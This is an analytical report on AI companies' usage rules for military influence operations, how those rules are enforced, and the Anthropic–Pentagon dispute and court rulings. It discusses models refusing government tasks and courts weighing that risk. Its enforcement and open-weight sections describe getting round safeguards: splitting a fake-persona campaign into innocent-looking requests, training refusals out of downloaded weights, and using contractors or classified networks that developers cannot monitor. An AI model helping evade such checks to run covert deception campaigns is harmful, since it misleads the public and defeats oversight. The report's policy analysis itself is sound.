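Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), which took effect on 12 November, has more detailed rules. Customers may not use fake personas, accounts or news outlets to mislead people about who is speaking or "how widely a view is held". They may not hide who sponsors a message meant to influence the public or officials, or spread it through seemingly independent websites to disguise a common source. They also may not build or sell tools for such campaigns. In separate guidance on AI agents, Anthropic tells customers not to "automate influence operations". Taken literally, that would rule out SOCOM's automated reply system even if it posted under the military's own name, although Anthropic probably had covert campaigns in mind.

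The rule on hidden sponsors applies to true messages as well as false ones. An army would break the rule if it secretly paid for a news site and used Claude to write its articles, even if the articles were accurate.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), effective 20 November, do not contain the terms "influence operation" or "disinformation". Customers may not "manipulate or deceive people" or exploit their vulnerabilities, and the specific bans include impersonation and election interference. In practice, OpenAI treats covert campaigns as a violation. When it closed the Burke Institute accounts in August, it defined covert influence operations as "deceptive attempts to manipulate public opinion or influence political outcomes" by people who hide their identity or intentions.

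| Subject | OpenAI, 20 November 2026 | Anthropic, 12 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Covert influence | No separate rule, but general bans on deceit and manipulation | Bans deceptive campaigns and the tools for them |
| Disinformation | Not named | Bans "deceptive or misleading information" about people, groups or events |
| Impersonation | Banned | Bans impersonating real people, and inventing people to mislead an audience |
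| Manipulation | Bans manipulating people or exploiting their vulnerabilities | Bans products that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to impair decisions |
| Political campaigning | Bans campaign messages at scale, honest or not | Bans deceptive campaigning only |
| Military use | Needs OpenAI's approval; no weapons work | No weapons work or "battlefield management"; no general ban on military customers |

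OpenAI's ban on political campaigning covers only some military influence work. Its *Political Campaigning Restrictions* limits the term to messages for or against "a candidate, political party, or ballot measure", which includes a campaign aimed at a foreign election but not one urging villagers to report insurgents. Where the ban applies, OpenAI forbids messages tailored to individuals or groups even if a human reviews each one, so the human oversight that SOCOM promises would not make them acceptable.

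Neither company makes an exception for deceiving an enemy. Under Anthropic's ordinary rules, a customer could not use Claude to mislead foreign soldiers about the time of a raid, because that would be misleading information about an event. Military deception of this kind is lawful and has long been part of war. A company that sells to armed forces will eventually have to decide whether it intends to forbid it.

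### Google, xAI, Meta and Mistral

Google's December 2024 prohibited-use policy for generative AI bans deceiving people by impersonating someone without disclosure or by passing off AI text as human work. It also bans deceptive claims about government or democratic processes. Google can make exceptions where the public benefit outweighs the harm. In February 2025, it dropped from its AI Principles a pledge not to work on weapons or on surveillance that breaks international norms, but the pledge had not mentioned influence operations. In its much shorter policy of early 2025, xAI mostly told users to obey the law, avoid harming people and respect the model's safeguards.

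These texts may not matter much for Pentagon work. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* reported in early 2026 that Google, xAI and OpenAI had agreed to lift the guardrails that apply to ordinary users. Axios did not specify which guardrails, so it is unclear whether they included the rules on deception.

Meta and Mistral, a French developer, have released many of their models as open weights, so the licences matter more than the rules for any hosted service. Meta's licence for its Llama models forbids disinformation, fake online engagement and presenting the model's output as human. It also forbids military use, but in November 2024 Meta announced that American defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama. Mistral has published many of its models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which does not restrict what they are used for. Someone who downloads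 one can use it for a covert campaign without breaking any agreement with Mistral.

### How the rules have changed

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI banned the use of its models for "military and warfare". The rewritten policy it published that day dropped those words but kept the ban on weapons work. OpenAI's changelog describes the new version as clearer and more specific to each service, and does not mention the military. In 2025, OpenAI's *Usage policies* required the company's approval for "national security or intelligence purposes", and the November 2026 version adds law enforcement.

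Removing the general ban made it easier for OpenAI to sell to the Pentagon, but did not by itself allow covert influence work, because the company still had rules against deception. The government work OpenAI described afterwards was unremarkable. It was helping DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, with cyber defence, and the US Agency for International Development was using ChatGPT to reduce paperwork.

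Anthropic has loosened its rules on political persuasion and made its rules on deception more explicit. In June 2024, Anthropic forbade customers to promote any "political candidate, party, issue or position". On a strict reading, this barred a military from using Claude to write even an honest radio script, broadcast under its own name, defending the presence of a foreign base. In September 2025, Anthropic narrowed the rule to deceptive political uses and the targeting of voters. By November 2026, it had also removed the ban on targeting voters through their personal data, according to a comparison of the two texts in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026).

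These changes benefited open military messaging, along with every charity and political campaign. The published reasons do not suggest that a military customer asked for them. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) explains the new section on deceptive campaigns as a response to state media, "government propaganda offices" and commercial firms that had used Claude to run fake accounts and news sites. Anthropic had already banned this, but the rules were spread across four sections.

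### Which rules bind a government

When an American agency buys Claude as a standard product through the government's central purchasing schedule, the 2025 version of Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* for such buyers requires it to obey the ordinary usage policy and answer reasonable questions about how it uses the model. Anthropic can suspend or end access after a breach, as far as federal contract law permits.

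Anthropic cannot easily tighten the rules partway through an order, because under the same terms a new usage policy generally does not apply until the agency places a new order or buys more services. An agency that ordered Claude in the summer of 2026 might therefore still be working under the September 2025 policy. This makes little difference for influence work, because the older policy also banned deceptive campaigns.

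Anthropic can also sign a contract with looser limits if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate. As of December 2025, Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* gives the example of letting selected agencies use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis. Anthropic adds that all its other restrictions remain, "including those prohibiting use for disinformation campaigns". An agency with this exception could use Claude to trace how a rumour spread through a foreign city, but not to write a rumour for a disinformation campaign.

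This is the clearest public evidence that a frontier company kept its limits on influence work while loosening other rules for a government. The evidence is incomplete because the exception covered only models at AI Safety Level 2, a tier in Anthropic's risk policy, and by December 2025 Anthropic had placed its strongest models in a higher tier. Axios quotes a spokesperson as saying that Anthropic was the first company to supply customised models to national security customers, but the terms for those models are not public.

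The ban on disinformation campaigns is documented only up to December 2025, and nobody outside the contracts can tell whether it is still in them. Anthropic's current policy still lets it tailor restrictions for governments, but does not list any that must stay in place. In early 2026 Anthropic said its talks with the Pentagon were about two "hard limits", on fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Influence work is not one of them, which could mean that Anthropic was willing to allow it or just that the Pentagon had not challenged the existing rule.

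OpenAI decides case by case. It may exempt a particular partner from some of its rules, for a particular use and under written conditions. In July 2026 it published the principles it applies to national security work, in which OpenAI rules out:

- mass domestic surveillance;
- high-stakes decisions, including decisions to use force, without appropriate human judgement;
- evading legal obligations, oversight or accountability.

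This list does not include deceiving a foreign population, and OpenAI declines to exclude "offensive and defensive military operations" as a category. But it does not promise to approve influence work, and a reviewer could turn down a request because OpenAI wants its government work to "benefit people". OpenAI compares its decisions to a growing body of case law but plans to share the precedents only within the company, so the public may never learn how it ruled on a request for propaganda.

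In the same document, OpenAI argues that democracies should not go without these tools while adversaries use them with fewer scruples. Defenders of military influence work make a similar argument about rivals. But OpenAI is discussing national security in general and does not mention influence operations, so the passage is weak evidence that rivalry has loosened OpenAI's rules on them.

OpenAI's February 2026 contract with the Pentagon for classified networks is broader. According to the excerpts in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the Pentagon may use the system for "all lawful purposes", with conditions on autonomous weapons, surveillance of Americans and other high-stakes decisions. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use the system. Psychological operations units belong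 to the armed services, so this requirement would not exclude them.

The Intercept (2026) noted that OpenAI had released only snippets of the contract. None of them concerns influence operations, though an unreleased clause might. If no clause does, American law sets the limit, and it leaves the military considerable freedom to influence foreign audiences.

### How companies enforce their rules

A company that hosts its own model can enforce a ban on covert campaigns in four main steps:

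1. **Account checks.** The company verifies who the customer is and where it operates.
2. **Automated classifiers.** Separate software scans requests and answers, and blocks or flags suspicious ones.
3. **Refusals.** The model itself declines requests that its maker has trained it to decline.
4. **Human review.** Investigators study flagged accounts, compare the model's output with posts on social media, and decide on a penalty.

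Rijo points out that Anthropic used to penalise customers if it learned of a violation, whereas it can now warn, limit or suspend those it only suspects of one. Anthropic also offers adjusted safeguards to approved specialists in cybersecurity and the life sciences, but it has announced no such programme for influence work.

Influence campaigns are hard to catch with any of these steps because each request looks innocent. A post complaining about the price of rice is harmless until 200 fake accounts publish versions of it. Chen and his co-authors found that commercial models almost never refused to argue an assigned political position. Refusals would therefore probably stop only operators who describe their plans, as the Chinese police user did when asking for help against Takaichi. Investigators who search for the posts afterwards are likely to catch more operators than refusals do.

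Enforcement gets harder when the customer is a military, works through a contractor, or runs the model itself.

| Step | Classified network | Contractor's account | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account checks | The military passes them | The company may not know who the client is | None |
| Classifiers | Work if the company can run them there | Work, but the purpose may be hidden | None, unless the user adds them |
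| Refusals | Remain, unless the contract provides a version without them | Remain | The user can train them away |
| Human review | Needs staff with security clearances | Works for the account, but not for whatever happens outside it | None |

OpenAI's arrangement with the Pentagon has stronger safeguards than the first column might suggest. OpenAI runs the model in the cloud rather than handing over a copy, operates its own classifiers, has security-cleared staff involved and says it will not supply models with "guardrails off". But it describes these measures as protection for its three red lines, on domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and automated high-stakes decisions. Classifiers built for those purposes might not flag a batch of fake comments, and if the contract allows the comments, staff would have no reason to intervene. Even if staff objected, they could hardly publicize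 the case the way OpenAI does when it catches a Russian campaign.

When a military uses a model through a contractor, the developer may not know what the model is used for. The US military used Claude through the software company Palantir during the raid that captured Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president. A senior official told Axios that an Anthropic executive later asked Palantir whether Claude had been involved. Anthropic denied discussing specific operations with the Pentagon, or with industry partners beyond routine technical matters.

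Services that give other people direct access to OpenAI's models need the company's approval, but applications that only use a model internally are exempt from that rule. A contractor that sold the military a finished influence product would still need approval for national security work, but OpenAI would depend on the contractor to ask for it.

### Open-weight models as a way round refusal

Open-weight models used to be much weaker than closed ones. The best of them, most of which are Chinese, are now only months behind.

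A military that met with refusals could switch to an open-weight model, and its posts would probably be only modestly less persuasive. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, an unmodified DeepSeek model moved people about two-thirds as far as Claude did.

In June 2026 Representative Richard McCormick proposed that the Pentagon brief the House Armed Services Committee by 15 March 2027 on how it already uses open-weight models and whether it plans to adopt more. The proposal notes that such models can run on the military's own premises, which could suit secure settings, and that users can alter them. It does not mention influence operations or refusals, so it is evidence only of a general interest in open-weight models.

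Another amendment in the same package, from Representative Don Bacon, would require the Pentagon to identify "covered" AI companies and remove their products from its systems. If those companies include Chinese developers, as seems likely, American units would lose the strongest open-weight models and have to use American or European ones.

OpenAI and Anthropic also try to stop customers from using their models to improve someone else's models. Since November, OpenAI has forbidden customers to use its models to supply scores, rankings or rewards for training a substitute for its products. This could affect a contractor that used GPT to judge thousands of draft messages and then trained an open-weight model to write like the highest-rated ones. The rule would not clearly apply if the contractor only used GPT to pick the best drafts, without training a model.

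### What the law adds

Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs their ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A companion rule bans exploiting people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Anthropic's rule on manipulation uses much of the same language but does not require significant harm, so as written it is stricter than the law.

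The Act does not apply to AI systems marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This exclusion covers private contractors as well as armies. Because of the word "exclusively", a general-purpose model on public sale remains subject to the Act even if an army buys it. An influence system that a contractor builds on that model solely for the army can be exempt. If a government later used that system for a civilian purpose, such as a health campaign, the Act would apply to that use.

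International law bars states from coercing one another over matters that each is entitled to decide for itself, such as its political system or foreign policy. In its 1986 judgment on American support for rebels in Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice treated coercion as the defining element of unlawful intervention. Ordinary persuasion is not coercive, even when it comes from a foreign government. Lawyers and governments disagree about whether large-scale covert deception, such as a campaign that gives voters the wrong polling date, is coercive.

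The rules for armed conflict are clearer. A force may mislead its enemy with ruses, but it may not make threats whose main purpose is to terrorise civilians. But most influence work takes place in peacetime, when a contract that permits "all lawful purposes" leaves open legal questions to the military's own lawyers.

### Five hundred posts in invented voices

Suppose an American psychological operations unit asks a model to write 500 social media posts in the voices of invented fishermen, teachers and shopkeepers. The posts will tell people in a coastal country that foreign trawlers are emptying their waters. The claim is true, the Pentagon has approved the programme, and nobody will disclose who wrote the posts.

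If the unit used an ordinary Claude account, it would break at least two of Anthropic's rules, even though the claim is accurate. The invented speakers would mislead readers about how many local people hold the view, and the unit would be hiding its sponsorship. The same should be true under the government exception as it stood in December 2025, because Anthropic had kept its other restrictions. A newer contract could have different rules.

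The unit would need approval to use an ordinary ChatGPT account because this is national security work, and the fake identities would also break the ban on deceit. The ban on campaigning would apply only if the posts supported or attacked a party, a candidate or a ballot measure, for example by blaming the fisheries minister shortly before an election. On the classified network, the published part of OpenAI's contract would allow the posts if they were lawful, which they probably would be because the audience is foreign and the programme has the required approval. The unit could use a downloaded Mistral model under the Apache licence without asking anyone's permission.

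Whether anyone would stop the unit depends partly on how it phrased the request. A hosted model might well refuse if an officer explained the plan, but if the officer asked for ten short monologues by worried fishermen, and made similar requests for a week, each request would look like creative writing. If the unit used an ordinary account, investigators could still find the posts on social media and trace them back to it, though they would probably have no reason to look if the unit used a classified network.

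Whether the policies allow the request depends on who is named as the source of the posts and how they are used. If the unit published them under its own name, it would satisfy Anthropic's rules on deception, though it would still need OpenAI's approval. The posts would also no longer look like a local outcry, which was presumably the reason for inventing 500 people. If the unit wanted the same posts to train software that detects fake accounts, no audience would be deceived and Anthropic's rule on fake personas would not apply. A classifier could not distinguish these uses from the text of the 500 posts alone.

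## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over permitted uses

By July 2025 the Pentagon had awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. In March 2026 it formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, after the company would not agree to let the military use its model for every lawful purpose. This is the best-documented case of a military customer pressing a frontier AI company over its usage rules, because Anthropic sued and the government had to produce emails and memos. The dispute was about surveillance and weapons, so it bears only indirectly on influence operations.

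Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes Anthropic's relationship with the Pentagon, including a two-year contract to bring AI into the Pentagon's work in general. Since March 2025 the military had used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security customers, through other companies' platforms. By January 2026 the terms allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. They had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and kills people without a human decision. The Pentagon had worked under both limits and given Anthropic a Top Secret clearance while they were in force.

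### From "all lawful uses" to a blacklist

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept a clause that would let the department, its contractors and subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". From December to March, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged draft wording by email.

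Defence secretary Pete Hegseth extended the demand to every Pentagon contract for AI services on 9 January 2026, when he ordered officials to add "any lawful use" language to them. The order does not single out weapons or surveillance, so it would apply equally to a contract for the influence software on SOCOM's wish list.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon and its partners. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to supply what national defence needs, to obtain Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused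 publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" provide such access.

The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. His formal letters, dated 3 March, reached Anthropic on 4 March. The Pentagon's chief information officer then told its offices to remove Claude within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which cites the appeal court's opinion. Yet on the morning of 4 March, Michael had written to Amodei in an email about the latest draft contract, "I think we are very close here".

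The Pentagon cancelled the $200 million agreement, but the other penalties threatened to cost Anthropic much more. The company told Judge Lin that the penalties could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars if they stood in full. More than 100 business customers contacted it with doubts about dealing with a blacklisted firm, and one partner switched to a rival's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Most of the financial pressure therefore came from the threat to Anthropic's other business, and a company that earned little from the military could face the same kind of threat.

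### The Pentagon's case and Anthropic's

The Pentagon argues that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out. Voters can remove a president who misuses the military but have no say over who runs a software company. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over operational decisions. The company sets general limits in advance, while commanders have to act in situations that nobody foresaw when the contract was drafted.

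The Pentagon also has a practical concern, since a unit that depends on a model needs to know it will work. Michael stated that Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon in December 2025 that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of Anthropic's limits. That would be hard to do in the middle of a battle. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), published by the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, makes a similar argument. It accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of essential technology keeping control over lawful military uses.

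Anthropic denies that it wanted a role in operations. It told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill American troops or civilians. It also argued that surveillance law predates AI that can combine huge amounts of information about Americans. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) adds that Amodei knew of no military operation that the limits had obstructed, and that he offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

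Once the military has installed Claude on a classified system, Anthropic cannot see the prompts, change the model or switch it off. This largely addresses the concern that the company might intervene during an operation, but does less to address the concern that the model itself might refuse a task, since refusals learned in training stay in the installed copy. The Pentagon tests each new version before using it, which should catch many such refusals but could miss one that appears only in unusual circumstances.

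Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, WFMD reports. If that is accurate, Anthropic's limits would have ruled out little that the military wanted to do, and the dispute was mainly about who had the right to set them. In that case, the Pentagon could object just as strongly to a company's ban on deceptive influence operations, even if no unit planned to run one.

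### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth relied on two laws. The first, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, lets the defence secretary keep a supplier out of the Pentagon's national security systems if an adversary might sabotage or subvert them. The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (in particular 41 U.S.C. § 4713), applies to software and information technology services more broadly, and a designation under it could lead to exclusion across the whole government. Companies must challenge a designation under the second law directly in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, so on 9 March Anthropic sued both there and in San Francisco.

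| | District court, San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, 2–1 for the Pentagon |
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | The 2018 act |
| Other government actions under review | Trump's order to all agencies and Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic | None |
| Whether Anthropic was a supply chain risk | No | Yes, with "ample support" for the Pentagon's view |
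| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential |
| Whether Anthropic had a fair chance to respond | No | Yes |

Judge Lin found the government's evidence weak. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memo by Michael, who called Anthropic a "hostile party" that might disable Claude during a war. In court, the government backed away from the claim that Anthropic had secret access to deployed models, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Its remaining reason was a lack of trust, which Michael had linked to Anthropic's statements in the press.

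Judge Lin also thought the government had not behaved as if it feared sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to use a law that would have treated Claude as essential to national security, and Michael had kept negotiating after the designation. In April, according to news reports she cites, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began using Anthropic's new Mythos model. She concluded that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech.

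The D.C. Circuit majority gave more weight to the risk of refusals. The court observed that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down and cause important operations to fail (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). He and Judge Neomi Rao held that the president and the secretary must decide how to balance such risks. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

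The courts split partly because the laws differ. The 2018 act covers the risk that someone might "otherwise manipulate" a product, which is arguably broader than the older law's "otherwise subvert". But this difference does not explain why the courts disagreed about the government's motive, since they were considering largely the same events.

That disagreement matters to other companies. If Judge Lin is right, the government punished Anthropic for arguing in public, so a company that refused the clause quietly might lose only the contract. If the D.C. Circuit is right, refusing the clause can be enough to justify exclusion, and a company that insisted on a ban on covert influence operations could then risk all its Pentagon work. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that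 the ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their status.

Neither ruling prevents the Pentagon from insisting on the clause. Anthropic never asked the courts to make the Pentagon buy Claude, and MeriTalk notes that Judge Lin left the department free to choose another supplier by lawful means. Even if Anthropic wins completely, the January order could still apply to every new AI contract.

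On 13 October Anthropic asked for either the same three judges or the full D.C. Circuit to reconsider the decision. It argued that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not ruled by 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full court would probably hear the case. The prediction was based on three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch.

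In the meantime, the designation under the 2018 act keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems and out of contractors' work for the Pentagon. Judge Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's other business with those contractors and its sales to civilian agencies.

The two designations have caused some confusion. The Congressional Research Service describes the D.C. Circuit's refusal in April to suspend one of them as undoing an injunction Judge Lin granted in March. But her injunction concerned the other designation, and her August order states that it limited the damage to Anthropic. The Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says* reports that Michael insisted in early September that the company was still a supply chain risk. He was not necessarily defying Judge Lin, because the designation under the 2018 act was still in place.

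### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

OpenAI announced its agreement for classified networks within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. It accepted use for "all lawful purposes", but says it kept its own safeguards on the system and obtained protections on the two issues over which Anthropic lost its contract.

Only excerpts of the contract are public, so it is hard to tell how much this protection adds to existing law. In an internal memo that leaked in March, Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater". He was not a neutral judge, since OpenAI had just won work that Anthropic had lost.

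Less is known about the terms that Google and xAI accepted, though Axios reported that both had agreed to lift the guardrails that apply to ordinary users. Hegseth told Anthropic on 24 February that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had "never raised" the company's concerns. He was trying to win a negotiation, so he may have exaggerated how readily they had agreed. Some employees of OpenAI and Google had doubts and filed a brief in support of Anthropic, acting in a personal capacity.

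Once several suppliers have accepted such terms, a company that refuses has less bargaining power, because the Pentagon can replace it with little loss. Amodei's offer to help the Pentagon move to another supplier suggests that he understood this. A competitor that tried to keep a ban on influence operations could not cite OpenAI's published terms as a precedent.

### Influence operations and the general clause

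Neither Judge Lin's statement of the facts nor the history of the dispute in Anthropic's appeal brief mentions influence operations, propaganda or disinformation. The published excerpts of OpenAI's contract do not mention them either. There is no sign that the Pentagon demanded the clause in order to run influence campaigns, or that Anthropic refused it in order to prevent them.

The court papers give some indication of what Anthropic was prepared to allow. In December 2025 its public terms for selected government agencies still prohibited disinformation campaigns, but that winter it was offering the Pentagon much looser terms. According to Judge Lin, Anthropic agreed to eliminate "most restrictions" but refused to drop two. Bot Mutiny, citing the October petition, reports that it agreed to drop all but those two. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) states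 that the company "largely agreed" to the Pentagon's request, with the same two exceptions. If the Pentagon's terms included the ban on disinformation campaigns, Anthropic probably offered to drop it.

This inference could be wrong. Judge Lin does not list the restrictions Anthropic was willing to drop. The Pentagon's terms may never have included the ban, since by January they already permitted offensive cyber operations, which go well beyond the intelligence analysis Anthropic gave as its public example. The Pentagon also never signed the new contract, so any concession may not have taken effect. An offer to one customer also does not show that Anthropic had stopped caring about deceptive campaigns, because in November 2026 it gave ordinary customers more detailed rules against them.

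If the inference is right, the two sides had little to argue about on influence operations. The Pentagon wanted every lawful use, and Anthropic was offering all but two. Either side's terms would have let a psychological operations unit use Claude for lawful propaganda aimed at foreigners, including propaganda that hid its source. Listing the two exceptions might have made this permission clearer, because it would have been hard to argue later for a third, unwritten one.

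A general clause can allow such work without anyone explicitly requesting it. Suppose a unit wants radio scripts that appear to come from an invented opposition group in a foreign country. Under a company's ordinary rules, the unit would have to explain the plan to get an exception. Someone at the company would have to decide whether to help, and colleagues who found out could object. Under an "any lawful use" clause, the unit can go ahead once the Pentagon's lawyers agree that the operation is legal. The company makes no decision about the propaganda, and it may never learn about the scripts if the model runs on a classified network.

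Anthropic would have found a limit on influence operations harder to defend with the arguments it used. It could not easily have claimed that Claude was too unreliable, because experiments show that models, including Claude, write persuasive messages very well. Its argument about outdated law would have worked better, since much of the law on foreign influence was written before one operator could run thousands of fake personas. Otherwise, it would have had to argue that deceiving foreign civilians is wrong even when it is legal, and the Pentagon would probably have considered that judgment outside a supplier's role.

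The Pentagon's principle that elected leaders decide on lawful operations would apply fully to propaganda. But the danger it cites of a model failing at a critical moment would be smaller, unless the operation depended on speed, because officers could write a leaflet themselves or use another model.

### Permission and training

The Pentagon was asking for permission to use a model it already admired. Hegseth's alternative to an agreement was to compel Anthropic to provide its services without the restrictions. Judge Lin's account of the negotiations includes no request to make Claude more persuasive or to train it for influence work. If Anthropic had accepted the clause on 27 February, the rules for using Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks would have changed, but the model would have been no more persuasive.

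The rules were already difficult to enforce. Claude Gov gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the software cannot block anything. A unit that used Claude for a forbidden campaign would have broken the contract, but Anthropic would probably have found out only from a leak or from its partner. The Pentagon was therefore fighting for a legal right to do things that Anthropic could technically stop only through whatever refusals it had trained into the model.

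Government customers have influenced when Anthropic's models refuse requests. The company trained Claude Gov to work with classified material that the commercial version may refuse to handle. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic worked with its partners to make the model usable for the agency. Similar changes could remove refusals as an obstacle for an influence unit without making the model more persuasive.

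The government's remaining worry about training also concerned restrictions. It told Judge Lin that Anthropic might secretly alter a future version in advance to reflect "its moral and policy judgments". The Pentagon might well therefore ask next for a model that refuses less. Commercial models already argue political positions readily, so influence units would need such a model mainly for tasks that other models are more likely to treat as harmful, such as targeting a named critic and exploiting that person's weaknesses.
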